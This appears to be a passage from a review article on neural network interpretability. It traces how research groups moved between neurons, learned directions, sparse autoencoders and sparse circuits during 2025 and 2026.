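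The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues admit that polytopes are "far more difficult to reason about than directions". They label each polytope with a list of which neurons are on and which are off, so the method still relies on the neurons that the move to directions was meant to leave behind. On a more modest reading, researchers can keep using directions but should check the range of activations in which each one keeps its meaning. This applies especially to steering, where researchers often push features far beyond their normal values.

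### How positions changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. It had trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, and those that used SAE features generalised worse to new kinds of data than ordinary linear probes. The team had lost confidence in SAEs as a way of finding directions without labels, but it was not going back to neurons, since a linear probe also uses a direction.

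OpenAI instead tried to train networks that are untangled from the start. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts this approach with earlier attempts to untangle dense networks, and calls it a complement to the study of ordinary models and "a very ambitious bet". OpenAI plans either to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models or to find more efficient ways of training models to be interpretable.

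Anthropic researchers continued to work with learned directions, but in 2025 they traced circuits with cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. The May 2026 text of "Scaling Monosemanticity" still includes their earlier warning that superposition has had little testing.

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, have made the most direct case for returning to neurons. They write that "it seems prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first" until researchers know more about what a network's true features are like, and they want every new dictionary-learning method to be compared with MLP neurons. They also suggest that newer architectures may be making neurons more useful. Many current models have MLPs that multiply two values, which may let them hold more features while staying sparse, and some send each token through only a few of many separate MLPs. The researchers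 did not test this hypothesis by comparing architectures.

The graduate course textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also teaches learned directions, with sections on polysemanticity and superposition and on using SAEs to discover features. In November, Barez and colleagues reported that researchers had increasingly moved from neurons to other units, but they did not commit to directions as the replacement. They also cited Arora and colleagues' finding that MLP activations may be more interpretable than other parts of the network without any learned directions.
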